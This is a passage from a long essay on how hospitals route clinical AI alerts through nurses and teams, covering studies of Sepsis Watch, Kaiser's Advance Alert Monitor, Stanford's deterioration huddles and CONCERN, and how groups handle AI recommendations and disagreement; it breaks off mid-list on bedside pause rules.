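At Duke University Hospital, earlier computer alerts had tired the staff without improving patients' outcomes. When the hospital launched Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018, it therefore sent the output to rapid response nurses and added nothing to the emergency doctors' screens. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes a trained model that estimated each patient's risk every hour and separate rules that checked every five minutes whether the patient already met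 the hospital's criteria for sepsis. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria and about seven were at high risk.

The patient with the broken leg would appear on the nurse's tablet as a red card. The nurse, who also has duties elsewhere in the hospital, would read the record and phone the emergency doctor. If the doctor replied that pain explained the pulse, the nurse would move the patient to a monitoring list. Patients join the treatment list only after the attending doctor has reviewed the case and confirmed that they need treatment.

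The doctor starts that review having heard that both the software and an experienced nurse are concerned, so it is closer to a primed check than to the independent review Sendak and colleagues describe. The phone call protects the patient mainly by connecting someone who has read the score with someone who can examine the leg.

At first, the hospital's rapid response nurse phoned a charge nurse, who managed arrivals and was supposed to pass messages to the bedside nurse. The team soon found it was better to call the bedside nurse directly about treatments that were due. It also began using a feature of the electronic record that names the doctor to call first for each patient, because a nurse with an urgent warning could otherwise spend time finding out which doctor was responsible for the patient.

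The 2020 paper contains no results for patients after the launch. Before the launch, 51% of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department received antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours, and 8.9% died in hospital. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a later review, credits Sepsis Watch with better treatment but supports this only with figures from before the launch. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the approach was associated with faster antibiotics and other improvements in the process of care. Faster antibiotics are good for patients with sepsis, but doctors would also give antibiotics faster if they accepted false alarms more readily.

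Nguyen and colleagues also describe Telesepsis, which combined automated monitoring with nurse navigators and remote consultations in five emergency departments. Between the two periods compared, the share of sepsis patients who received the full set of required treatments rose from 68.4% to 78.3%. Because all three components changed at once, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the monitoring from that of the navigators or the consultations.

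### Remote screening at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente, which owns 21 hospitals in Northern California, first displayed its Advance Alert Monitor scores to clinicians at two pilot hospitals but later took them off the ward screens. Paulson, Dummett and colleagues (2020), in *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*, explain that the organisation placed a remote nurse between the software and the hospital's rapid response team. The programme handles about 16,000 alerts a year, roughly two per hospital per day.

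The score estimates the risk that a patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned move to intensive care within the next 12 hours. An alert goes out when that risk reaches 8%, so about 92 in 100 patients exactly at the threshold will not deteriorate in that time. Someone has to identify the other 8 or so without treating all 100 as emergencies.

Kaiser Permanente's slides give a timetable. Within an hour of the alert, the remote nurse reads the chart and calls the rapid response nurse. Within three hours, the rapid response nurse talks to the bedside nurse, has the vital signs taken again and calls the doctor. Within six hours, the doctor examines the patient and tells the team the plan. For the patient with the broken leg, the bedside nurse can mention the pain to the rapid response nurse, and a slower pulse after a painkiller would be good evidence against the alert. According to AHRQ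 PSNet, the agency's patient-safety site, the remote nurse contacts the rapid response nurse "as needed", so some alerts presumably never reach the ward.

In an invented example of such screening, 20 of 100 alerts are correct. The remote nurse passes on 18 of these and 24 of the 80 false alarms. The doctor hears about 42 patients instead of 100, and the share of alerts that are correct rises from 20% to 43%. If the doctor trusts screened alerts more and treats 70% of the false alarms that get through, compared with 50% without screening, about 17 patients are treated unnecessarily instead of 40. Screening reduces commission errors here even though the doctor becomes less careful, but it also stops two correct alerts.

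In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied 19 hospitals that adopted the programme one after another between 2016 and 2019. In 15,487 hospital stays, an alert led to a response. The comparison group was 28,462 stays in which the patient reached the same threshold before the hospital had the programme. Within 30 days of reaching the threshold, 15.8% of patients died with the programme and 20.4% without it. After adjusting for illness, age and trends over time, the researchers found that the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). They estimate that it prevented about three deaths per 1,000 ward patients.

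The study was large and its result is encouraging, but only the first three hospitals joined in a random order. Escobar and colleagues looked for changes in care that could explain the lower mortality, but found no clinically significant differences in treatments or in how often staff measured vital signs. They could not rule out a general change in hospital culture.

### Nurse and doctor alerted together at Stanford

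Stanford Hospital alerted a patient's nurse and doctor at the same time when the patient's Epic Deterioration Index reached 65. The index runs from 0 to 100 and updates every 15 minutes from 31 measurements. The hospital instructed both clinicians to hold a short meeting, or huddle, and to use a checklist of possible reasons for the patient's decline. They then had to consider preventive steps, but the hospital did not require any particular treatment.

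Sending the alert to both the nurse and the doctor is the quickest way to combine the score with what the nurse knows from the bedside. The nurse of the patient with the broken leg can tell the doctor in the first minute that the last painkiller has worn off. But both have seen the alert before they speak, so neither can offer a judgement formed without it, and a nurse may keep quiet if the doctor announces a diagnosis first.

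*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the alert on four wards using regression discontinuity. A patient whose highest score was 64 should be much like one whose highest score was 66, except that only the second triggered the alert. A sudden change in outcomes at the threshold of 65 is therefore probably due to the alert and what followed it. Of 9,938 patients, 963 had a highest score within seven points of the threshold.

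| Outcome | Estimated change at the threshold, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| Any of these, or death in hospital | −7.0 | −16.6 to 2.6 |
| Transfer to intensive care alone | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Death in hospital alone | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |

When the researchers ran the same analysis on patients without the alert, they found no significant change at 65, which supports their method. The main result is still fragile, because its interval nearly touches zero and includes zero when the analysis extends to patients more than nine points from the threshold. Staff also have some control over the main outcome. A nurse and doctor who are already discussing a patient may see less need to call the rapid response team, so calls could fall even if the patient were no better.

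### CONCERN and the nurse's own worry

The other three systems give a score to the people caring for the patient. CONCERN draws on how nurses monitor patients. According to CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients*, nurses who are worried about a patient monitor that patient differently, and may take the blood pressure an hour early or add a comment to the chart. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the model uses the frequency and timing of such assessments to produce an hourly risk score, which the entire team can see.

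According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, colleagues rarely view the concerns nurses record in the electronic chart. In a paper chart, a nurse could circle a worrying number in red or put a coloured sheet at the front. CONCERN's designers wanted it to make nurses' worries equally hard to miss.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested the system in a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns groups of patients to an intervention instead of individuals, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* lists deaths in hospital and length of stay as the primary outcomes. The American Medical Informatics Association, which was celebrating its own members' work, reported that the system reduced the risk of death by 35.6%, shortened the average stay by more than half a day and lowered the risk of sepsis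 by 7.5%. The 35.6% is a relative reduction, so on a ward where 2% of patients die, it would mean about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of benefit than the Kaiser or Stanford study. In a commentary for JournalFeed, Liu is enthusiastic but thinks hospitals should increase their intensive care capacity before adopting such a system. A better warning may achieve little if there are no beds for the patients it identifies.

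A score based on nurses' behaviour can also mislead. A nurse may often check a patient with a broken leg because of the pain, and this might raise the score. If the nurse then takes the higher score as confirmation that something is wrong, the nurse is mistaking the effect of their own extra checks for independent evidence. The doctor needs to know that the score and the nurse's concern are largely the same evidence, and should ask what the nurse has noticed.

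### Model, staff or conversation

None of these studies isolates the reason for any benefit. Kaiser's programme added remote nurses and provided round-the-clock rapid response nurses with no regular patients of their own. It also trained ward staff and introduced a standard procedure for palliative care. Escobar told Kaiser Permanente (2022) that the monitor "is not just a sophisticated statistical model". Gallo and colleagues likewise evaluated the score, the alert and the huddle as one package. CONCERN's trial can attribute a difference to the system as a whole, but any benefit could come from accurate predictions or from the display prompting nurses and doctors to talk.

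A simpler system gives some reason to think that the response matters a great deal. In *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017) studied two ward areas in a British hospital where electronic monitoring relayed abnormal vital signs directly to the rapid response team. Between the two periods they compared, notifications rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. Other changes between the periods may have contributed.

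But involving a rapid response team doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. Escobar and colleagues describe an earlier randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues in which such a team received the alerts. Patients went home sooner, but intensive care admissions and hospital deaths did not change. The wider evidence is also mixed. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of research related to nursing, includes one controlled study in which sepsis monitoring was followed by shorter stays and fewer deaths, and another that found no material effect. Of the 12 studies in *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems* that examined mortality, five found better survival and seven found no significant change.

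Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, planned to investigate which features of Stanford's new way of working produced its effects. A trial could separate those features more directly by giving some wards the alert alone, some a huddle at a fixed time each shift with no score, some both and some neither. If the fixed huddles worked as well as those prompted by the alert, the hospital would know that the benefit came mainly from the conversation.

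The studies also do not show whether staff caught wrong alerts, which matters most for overreliance. When Stanford tested its threshold on past patients, only about one alert in five was right. Most huddles were therefore probably about patients who were not about to deteriorate, and the published outcomes do not show how many of these patients received unnecessary treatment. Duke planned to measure overtreatment, but its 2020 paper was published too early to include results.

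A sepsis system in another emergency department sent each alert to a nurse, who decided whether to involve a doctor. Its developers chose nurses because they open charts often, whereas an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and miss an alert that appears only in an open chart. According to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, nurses passed on about 55% of the alerts, and those patients were more likely to receive antibiotics on time. To judge whether the nurses chose well, researchers would need to know how many of the patients whose alerts they did not pass on had sepsis.

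### Nurses' work between the score and the doctor

Someone has to turn a score into a message that a busy doctor will act on. *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins's 2020 ethnography of Sepsis Watch at Duke, found that rapid response nurses did most of this work. They repaired the habits and relationships that the new system had disrupted in the emergency department. They also negotiated the hierarchy between nurses and doctors, and thought carefully about how to tell a doctor about a patient's risk. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, a talk based on the same research, adds that the nurses used their knowledge of the team's schedules.

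In an invented example, a nurse has to phone a doctor about a Sepsis Watch alert. The nurse could say, "Sepsis Watch has your patient as high risk." Or the nurse could wait ten minutes until the doctor has finished a shift change, then say, "Have you had a chance to see the patient with the broken leg? The pulse is 120, and Sepsis Watch has flagged it. Could it just be pain?" The second version puts the score in terms the doctor can check, makes it easy to disagree, and still tells the doctor that the warning came from Sepsis Watch.

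Each of these adjustments can also do harm. A doctor may ignore a warning that sounds too tentative, and a ten-minute wait can become an hour. A nurse who has learned that one doctor resents such calls may stop making them when the evidence is borderline. The records would then look as if the nurse had carefully judged the alert to be false.

This translation was necessary because Duke's clinical leaders had accepted a model that was hard to interpret in exchange for better predictions. The nurse could not read out the model's reasons for a score and had to look for evidence in the chart. That search is a useful safeguard, because a nurse who finds nothing to support the score has a reason to question it.

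Much of the work fell outside the software's design. Sendak and colleagues report that rapid response nurses and emergency doctors had little contact before the launch, and that the project team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships in the final month. After the launch, the nurses began using a standard paper form alongside the tablet. The developers noticed and added some of the functions the tablet lacked to the next version, including comments for every patient. The whole project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting the trainees.

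If a hospital does not pay for this work, nurses have to fit it around their other duties. Duke's nurses covered Sepsis Watch while caring for patients throughout the hospital, so an emergency elsewhere could delay a call. Kaiser staffed the work by employing remote nurses and freeing rapid response nurses from regular patients. Escobar and colleagues acknowledge that many hospitals could not afford this, since Kaiser spread the cost over 21 hospitals.

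If managers cannot see the nurses' work, they may credit its results to the software. Another hospital could then buy the model without assigning nurses to handle its alerts, and find that doctors ignore the alerts or follow them without checking. Nobody would learn from the false alarms that nurses had handled either, because the nurses would have had nowhere to record their reasoning. The Duke ethnography covers one system in detail and does not measure how many errors the nurses prevented. But it identifies work that a hospital should list, staff and record before relying on nurses to catch the software's mistakes.

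### When no alert fires

All of these arrangements depend on the software raising an alert. When it misses a patient, the tablet shows no red card, the remote nurse has no chart to open and nobody calls a huddle, which limits how far routing can reduce omission errors.

Patients often deteriorate without triggering an alert. At its chosen threshold, Kaiser's model detects 49% of the deteriorations it is meant to predict, so about half of these patients would depend on ordinary care even if staff responded perfectly to every alert. Escobar and colleagues' percentages imply that about half of the hospital stays that ended in death never reached the threshold, although staff may have expected many of those deaths. In Stanford's own test, its score flagged only about one in five events when it had to give warning six to 18 hours ahead. Kaiser and Stanford defined and timed these events differently,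 so their figures cannot be used to rank the models.

A hospital can lower the alert threshold to catch more patients, but this also produces more alerts. Duke set its threshold partly so that one nurse would receive no more than four high-risk alerts an hour. The nurse's limited attention therefore helped determine which patients the system would miss.

Staff might neglect patients who have no alert because they assume the software is watching them. Kaiser's results are somewhat reassuring. Among 504,889 hospital stays without an alert, the adjusted risk of death within 30 days was 0.97 times what it had been without the programme (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02). But most of these patients were never in danger, so the average could hide harm to the few whom the model missed.

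The night case is a silent failure. Stanford's arrangement requires the nurse and doctor to meet when a patient's score reaches the threshold. This patient needed the nurse who noted the confusion to meet with the doctor who missed it, but with a score below the threshold, they would not have been told to.

Kaiser's model might have done better than the one in the night case because its inputs include breathing rate and neurological status. That would have helped only if someone had entered the patient's confusion where the model could use it, and a sentence in a nursing note might not have been enough. Even then, the timetable allowed up to six hours for a doctor's examination, so after an alert at 2 a.m., an examination at 8 a.m. would have met the target.

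Sepsis Watch also had separate rules that could identify such a patient if they met the sepsis criteria, even if the model's estimate was low. But the rules could only use data that staff had collected, and the junior doctor had ordered no blood tests. The model also depended on what staff had done, because its inputs included antibiotics and lactate tests, which doctors order when they already suspect sepsis. Such a model can give a low score partly because nobody has acted, and that score can then discourage staff from acting.

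CONCERN fits the night case best. If the nurse was worried enough to check the patient more often, the score could have risen and contradicted the "low risk of sepsis" beside it. But this depends on the nurse having time for those checks. On a short-staffed night, a worried nurse may chart no more than usual, and the model could score this as a lack of concern. The score could also stay low if the nurse read "low risk of sepsis" and felt reassured.

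To catch omission errors, a hospital also needs a way to start the conversation without a score. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* cites evidence that a nurse's concern is a valid reason to intervene before the vital signs change. A hospital could let nurses call the rapid response team based on concern alone, whatever the software displays. In the night case, the nurse would have to make that call minutes after a doctor had seen the patient and decided nothing more was needed.

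## Disagreement and group decisions

To change the patient's care in the night case, the nurse has to suspect that something is wrong, tell the doctor, and persuade the doctor to look again. If a hospital later learns only that "nobody objected", it cannot tell whether the nurse had no doubts or had doubts but kept quiet.

Speaking up means volunteering a concern, an idea or information about a problem to someone who may be able to act on it. Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, take this definition from workplace research. It covers only the step between noticing a problem and acting on it. A nurse can speak up clearly and still have no effect, and a team where nobody speaks up may have seen nothing wrong.

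### From a doubt to a changed decision

A doubt usually begins when someone notices that two things do not fit, which takes time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people saw an AI prediction at the start of a task. Those with more time were more likely to move far enough away from a wrong prediction. The participants were not experts in the task, but a nurse with eight patients is also short of time. A confident output can also lead people to dismiss a doubt. A nurse who has read "low risk of sepsis" may attribute a patient's confusion to old age or a bad night's sleep. Rank has a similar effect, because juniors often assume that a senior colleague knows something they don't.

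Someone who has a doubt may keep it private. Bienefeld and colleagues list the usual reasons: people fear embarrassment, are unsure that their knowledge is valid, and do not want to cause conflict or seem like poor team players. These fears all grow with the difference in rank. In an emergency, the speaker also has to interrupt. Software makes speaking up harder because a nurse who disagrees has to contradict both the doctor and the software's number, without a number of their own to offer.

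The doctor then has to take the objection seriously. A hurried doctor can answer the nurse by pointing to a low score, and looking again means leaving another patient. But persuading the doctor is useful only when the objection is right. In the Imperial College simulation, the scripted nurse changed the minds of two doctors, and both made worse decisions as a result.

### Intensive care teams and a self-adjusting ventilator

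Bienefeld and colleagues studied what happens just before clinicians voice a doubt. They put 180 doctors and nurses from a Swiss teaching hospital into 45 teams of four, and each team treated a simulated patient with a heart attack, severe injuries or septic shock. The "AI agent" was a ventilator that adjusts breathing support automatically, using measurements such as oxygen levels and lung mechanics. Participants had worked with it for almost three years on average. It offered no diagnosis, but clinicians could search its screens for clues.

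Observers coded 9,850 events from video. Two senior doctors scored each team's diagnosis and treatment against a checklist, and the researchers split the teams at the median into a better and a weaker half. Better teams did not speak up significantly more often (5.7 times per 20 minutes, compared with 4.7), and they did not consult the ventilator more often. The two groups differed in what they did after these actions. In the table, a value above 1.96 means the second action followed the first more often than expected by chance, and a value below −1.96 means less often.

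| Sequence | Better teams | Weaker teams |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the ventilator, then voiced a doubt | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Consulted the ventilator, then suggested a diagnosis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Asked a colleague, then voiced a doubt | −2.06 | −1.92 |
| Asked a colleague, then suggested a diagnosis | −2.68 | −3.03 |

In one exchange, a team member rejected a colleague's diagnosis by pointing to the low breathing volumes on the ventilator and adding that the right lung sounded unclear. The researchers suggest that people may find it easier to voice a doubt when they can attribute it to a machine. They also warn that clinicians who rely on machines for this may stop voicing equally valid doubts of their own.

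Skill could also explain the pattern. A clinician who reads ventilator curves well will spot problems on the screen, mention them and treat the patient better. The researchers compared each half of the teams with chance but reported no direct test between the halves. They also did not plant errors in the ventilator's output, so the study is about raising concerns with a machine's help, not catching its mistakes. In the night case, the machine supports the doctor, and the nurse has only an observation.

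### Student teams with a chatbot

A chatbot can answer a clinical question outright, which gives a team less to discuss. Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi (2026) tested this in a small randomised trial in Finland, reported in *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*. Forty-one final-year students in eight existing teams worked through the same 18 scenarios about injured patients, with video introductions, mannequins and questions. Four teams could consult ChatGPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, whenever they liked, while the other four worked without a model.

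Facilitators noticed that students with the model often turned to the laptop or read its answers in silence, while the other teams talked the cases through. They gave the teams without the model four teamwork ratings of 5, and the teams with it ratings of 3, 3, 4 and 5. Average response times barely differed (P = 0.88), probably because students with the model spent time reading instead of talking. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* reports similar findings from other research, in which people working with AI tended to keep to short exchanges about the task and elaborate less on what they knew.

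Both groups answered correctly in 14 of the 18 scenarios. The other four went as follows:

| Task | Teams correct without the model | Teams correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| List the structures in each compartment of the lower leg | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Describe how surgeons fix a broken shin bone with an internal nail | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Rank the complications of that operation | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
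| Say when a patient with a chest drain needs open chest surgery | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

In total, the teams without the model were right 67 times out of 72, and those with it 60 times out of 72. The four teams with the model were right and wrong in exactly the same scenarios, as one would expect if they had all relied on the same source. Some teams without the model also got two of the three shared failures wrong. The third, on chest surgery, is harder to attribute to the difficulty of the scenario, because every team without the model got it right.

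The trial is too small to settle the matter. Neither the difference in accuracy (P = 0.06) nor the difference in teamwork (P = 0.08) was statistically significant. The facilitators who rated the teams could see the laptop, so they knew which teams had the model. Their scale also gave credit for talking, and teams talk less when they are reading a screen. The researchers did not keep the students' questions or the model's answers, so nobody can check whether the model supplied the three wrong answers. All the teams wrote to the model in Finnish, and it made several factual errors in that language. The researchers registered the study on its last day, too late to constrain their analysis. A newer model might well have answered all 18 questions correctly, but students who read in silence would still struggle to catch any later mistakes.

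### Fear of conflict in trauma teams

Experienced clinicians worry about what disagreement with software will do to their team. Mastrianni and colleagues studied decisions about badly injured children, whose care a surgeon and an emergency doctor often lead together. They asked 35 clinicians from six US health systems, each working alone against a countdown, to decide in 12 recorded cases whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Some cases came with no AI support, some with a display that summarised the findings as they came in, and some with the same summary plus recommendations at the end. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

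With the summary and recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times those without AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). The summary alone had no clear effect (odds ratio 1.26, interval 0.79 to 1.98). The recommendations may not account for all of the improvement, because answers that clinicians settled on before any recommendation appeared were right 64% of the time in the recommendation cases and 55% of the time in the summary cases, although the two displays worked the same way up to that point. Part of this gap could arise because the count excludes early mistakes that clinicians later corrected.

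Sticking with an early answer protected clinicians from wrong recommendations but also kept them from benefiting from correct ones. Clinicians saw a wrong recommendation before finishing 71 of their decisions, and 34 of these decisions ended up wrong. In 26 of the 34, the clinician had chosen the wrong answer before the recommendation appeared. Only two involved a switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Correct recommendations prompted clinicians to switch from a wrong answer to the right one in 15 cases, but in 51 others clinicians kept their earlier wrong answer.

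Afterwards, clinicians said they feared that departing from a recommendation could make colleagues distrust them or expose them to legal action. One surgical resident expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency, assuming its training reflected the best standard. Others had no difficulty departing from the recommendations, and 12 participants ignored them altogether. A trauma team could easily include both kinds of doctor. Because everyone worked alone, the study could not measure how often conflict over AI recommendations occurs in teams.

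Clinicians in the design interviews wanted the whole team to see the display so everyone would share the same picture of the patient. That would help a team coordinate, but a colleague who disagreed would have to contradict a recommendation that everyone else had just read.

### Do groups follow AI more than individuals?

The most direct comparison of groups and individuals comes from outside medicine. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) recruited 326 people online to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw the prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that several US states have used. Ninety-three people decided alone. The others formed 92 groups of up to three and discussed each defendant in a chatroom until they agreed.

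Groups followed the tool more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and were no more accurate. The tool was right for only 57% of the defendants in the pool, so following it more closely helped groups little more than it hurt them. The chat logs show that groups often used the prediction as a starting point for discussion or as a tiebreaker. Using it as a tiebreaker is a mistake because members had already taken it into account when they formed their opinions, so the same evidence is counted twice.

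When groups overturned a wrong prediction, they were more confident than individuals who did the same. Groups whose members weighed the defendants' details differently relied on the tool less but were no more accurate. Assignment to group or individual work was not perfectly random, because anyone who waited more than five minutes for partners had to work alone.

A later experiment, reported in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, suggests the opposite. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) gave master's students in Italy 19 logic puzzles and a simulated chatbot that got six of the answers wrong. Twenty-two students worked alone with the chatbot, and others worked with it in teams of four. (The paper reports six teams, but its error counts fit seven.) Teams were less likely than individuals to abandon a correct answer for the chatbot's wrong one. Their final answers were right on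 75% to 79% of the puzzles, compared with 69% for individuals.

The experiments differ in two ways that may explain the conflict. Natali's students each wrote down their own answer before seeing the chatbot's, whereas Chiang's groups saw the prediction first. A logic puzzle also has a solution that one student can demonstrate to the others, while nobody in a chatroom can prove that a defendant will not reoffend. Clinical teams face both kinds of problem. A colleague can prove that a dose is ten times too high by doing the calculation aloud, but whether a confused patient with a fever has sepsis may remain uncertain for hours.

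### When discussion corrects an error and when it spreads one

The case for talking a decision through assumes four things about the group:

1. Its members do not all share the error.
2. Someone who sees the error, or knows a fact that reveals it, tells the others.
3. The others can recognise that this person is right.
4. The group then decides on the evidence, whatever the majority or the most senior member thought beforehand.

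Shared software weakens the first assumption, as the identical results of the Finnish teams suggest. The second often fails even without AI. Bienefeld and colleagues point out that groups spend more time discussing information everyone already has than information only one member has, and that hearing shared information confirmed makes it seem more important. If every doctor has read "low risk of sepsis" and only the nurse has seen the patient's confusion, the team will probably spend more time discussing the score than the confusion.

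The third and fourth assumptions determine how much a group gains. Suppose that three people each have the same probability of accepting a wrong recommendation, independently of one another. They might decide by majority vote, or the error might be so easy to demonstrate that anyone who sees it convinces the other two.

| Chance that one person accepts the error | Three people vote | One person who sees the error convinces the others |
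|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 1% |
| 40% | 35% | 6% |
| 60% | 65% | 22% |
| 80% | 90% | 51% |

Voting helps when most people would reject the error and does harm when most would accept it. The inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment roughly match the bottom row, so a vote among three of them would probably do worse than one of them alone. A group that listens to a single member's well-founded objection does better at every level, but only if the others can tell a sound objection from a confident mistake. Otherwise a single objector could also talk them out of correct advice.

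Majority votes can be accurate when people judge separately and are right more often than wrong. Natali and colleagues cite a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which groups of radiologists that began less accurate than an AI system could outperform it once the researchers combined the radiologists' separate judgements by majority vote, without any need for discussion.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*, the researcher Minson warns that collaboration increases overconfidence and that each additional person adds less benefit. A ward team that has agreed a patient is not septic may take longer to reconsider than a doctor who decided alone and still feels uneasy.

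### Breast-screening consensus meetings

Many European breast screening programmes have a formal procedure for disagreement. Two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and if they differ, a consensus meeting or a third reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. A programme can use AI in place of one reader or as an additional one, and people at the consensus meeting then also have to consider mammograms that only the AI has marked as suspicious.

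A colleague who marks a mammogram can explain in the meeting what looked wrong. Nobody in the room has the same stake in a mark made by software, and the radiologists may dismiss it after a quick look. How often they dismiss such flags says little about whether they were right to do so. Suppose that only the AI flags 1,000 mammograms, and 30 of these women have cancer. The meeting recalls 100 women, 20 of whom have cancer, and dismisses the other 900 flags. These figures are invented, but they show how differently one can describe the same performance:

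- The meeting rejected 90% of the AI's flags.
- It was right about 890 of the 900 women it did not recall, or 99%.
- It missed 10 of the 30 cancers that only the AI had flagged, or a third.

Recalling everyone would have found those ten cancers but also caused 890 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a needless recall does and how dangerous the missed cancers are.

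The radiologists would also learn about their two kinds of error at different speeds. Further tests usually reveal a needless recall within weeks, but a wrongly dismissed flag may become apparent only when the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening, a year or more later. A programme that wants to know how often its meetings reach the right decision therefore has to follow the women whose flags it dismissed and report the results to the radiologists, who will otherwise mostly remember the AI's false alarms.

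These meetings offer little protection against overreliance, because they are held only if the readers disagree. If the radiologist adopts the AI's mistake, there is no disagreement and so no meeting. Having the radiologist record a reading before seeing the AI's would prevent this, but the AI's correct flags would then help only at the meeting, where the group might dismiss them.

### Tumour boards

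At a tumour board, surgeons, cancer doctors, radiologists, pathologists and specialist nurses meet to agree on a patient's treatment. Unlike a screening meeting, the board discusses patients even when no one disagrees. The patient is usually absent, so most members rely on the records and whoever presents the case.

In an invented case, an AI system reads the record of a 74-year-old man with lung cancer, which describes him as active, and recommends an operation. The surgeon and the radiologist have read the recommendation and spend the board's discussion on how to remove the tumour. The specialist nurse spoke to the man yesterday and knows that he now gets breathless crossing a room. If the nurse mentions this, the surgeon will immediately see why it matters and can order a breathing test, so the third assumption is easily met. The second is more likely to fail, because the nurse may think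 the others already know or may find no chance to speak during a technical discussion.

The chair could ask whoever saw the patient last to speak before anyone presents the software's recommendation. This takes a minute and gives the board a fact that the software did not have. It would not help with an error that nobody present has the information to recognise, such as a misread tissue sample, which a pathologist would have to look at again.

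### Collecting views before showing the output

A group can prevent the AI's answer from dominating its discussion by having members write down their own views beforehand. Natali and colleagues compared two versions of this approach. After members had answered privately, some teams discussed the puzzle before seeing the chatbot's answer, and others saw it straight away. Teams that talked first were less prone to automation bias but more likely to reject correct advice. They got 75% of the puzzles right, compared with 79% for the other teams. With so few teams, this difference could easily be chance. The teams that talked first also had only one minute left to consider the advice, while the others had two minutes to discuss everything together.

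Individuals face the same trade-off. Mastrianni and colleagues cite research in which users found systems less useful when the systems made them decide first.

Even if a team sees an AI's conclusion late, it may benefit from seeing the facts early. In *It Depends on the Timing* (2023), online teams worked on a product development task in which each member held part of the information. A chatbot supplied further information that was critical to the decision. Teams that received it in the first half of the discussion made better decisions than those that received it in the second. A hospital could therefore show measurements and test results from the start, ask each person for a brief written opinion, and only then reveal the AI's score. Natali's more accurate teams also answered privately first, then saw the AI's output and held a joint discussion.

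Written opinions are most useful if everyone reveals them at the same time or the most junior person goes first. They also let the chair see who disagrees, which may not be clear from a show of hands after the consultant has spoken.

### Appointing someone to disagree

If nobody disagrees, the group can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the decision it is about to make. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) summarises older research in which this encouraged discussion but had two weaknesses: the others know the advocate is playing a role, and the advocate can lose acceptance in the group. That risk gives junior doctors particular reason to avoid the role.

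A language model could argue the opposing case instead. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) includes instructions for a model working with groups that are choosing among applicants. The model must name the group's current favourite, pick a rival, and give strong factual reasons for the rival in no more than 75 words, without inventing anything. For the patient in the night case, a similar message might read, "The team favours a simple fever. Sepsis would also explain the fast breathing and the new confusion."

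In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, researchers added such a model to groups of unequal rank. One junior member felt less isolated and said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." But juniors described its effect on the decisions as subtle, and one saw no point in the extra mental effort if the outcome stayed the same. Helping dissenters feel less isolated has some value on a ward, where people who feel isolated stop speaking up, but it does not show that groups with such a model make better decisions.

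A model can raise the confusion only if someone has recorded or mentioned it. If the same system writes both the recommendation and the objection, both may rely on the same wrong data. A devil's advocate who objects to every decision will mostly object to good ones, so colleagues will learn to disregard the objections. It seems more sensible to reserve the role for decisions that are hard to reverse and that everyone has accepted quickly, and to hear from someone who actually disagrees whenever there is such a person.

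### Pausing when the patient and the output conflict

Written opinions and an appointed dissenter are impractical when two people are at a bedside at 2 a.m. and one has to leave. A team could instead agree in advance to pause whenever certain conflicts arise. Mastrianni and colleagues mention "diagnostic timeouts", in which clinicians stop to reconsider a diagnosis, as a possible protection against hasty thinking, but they caution that slowing down has drawbacks in an emergency.

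A pause rule would change what the nurse has to do. Without one, the nurse has to tell a doctor that the doctor may be wrong. With one, the nurse only has to report that a listed finding is present while the score is low. The exchange might take a minute:

1. The nurse says, "New confusion, and the sepsis score is low. That's a pause."
2. The doctor counts the patient's breaths and checks for confusion in person.
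3. The doctor says aloud what would explain both the findings and the score.
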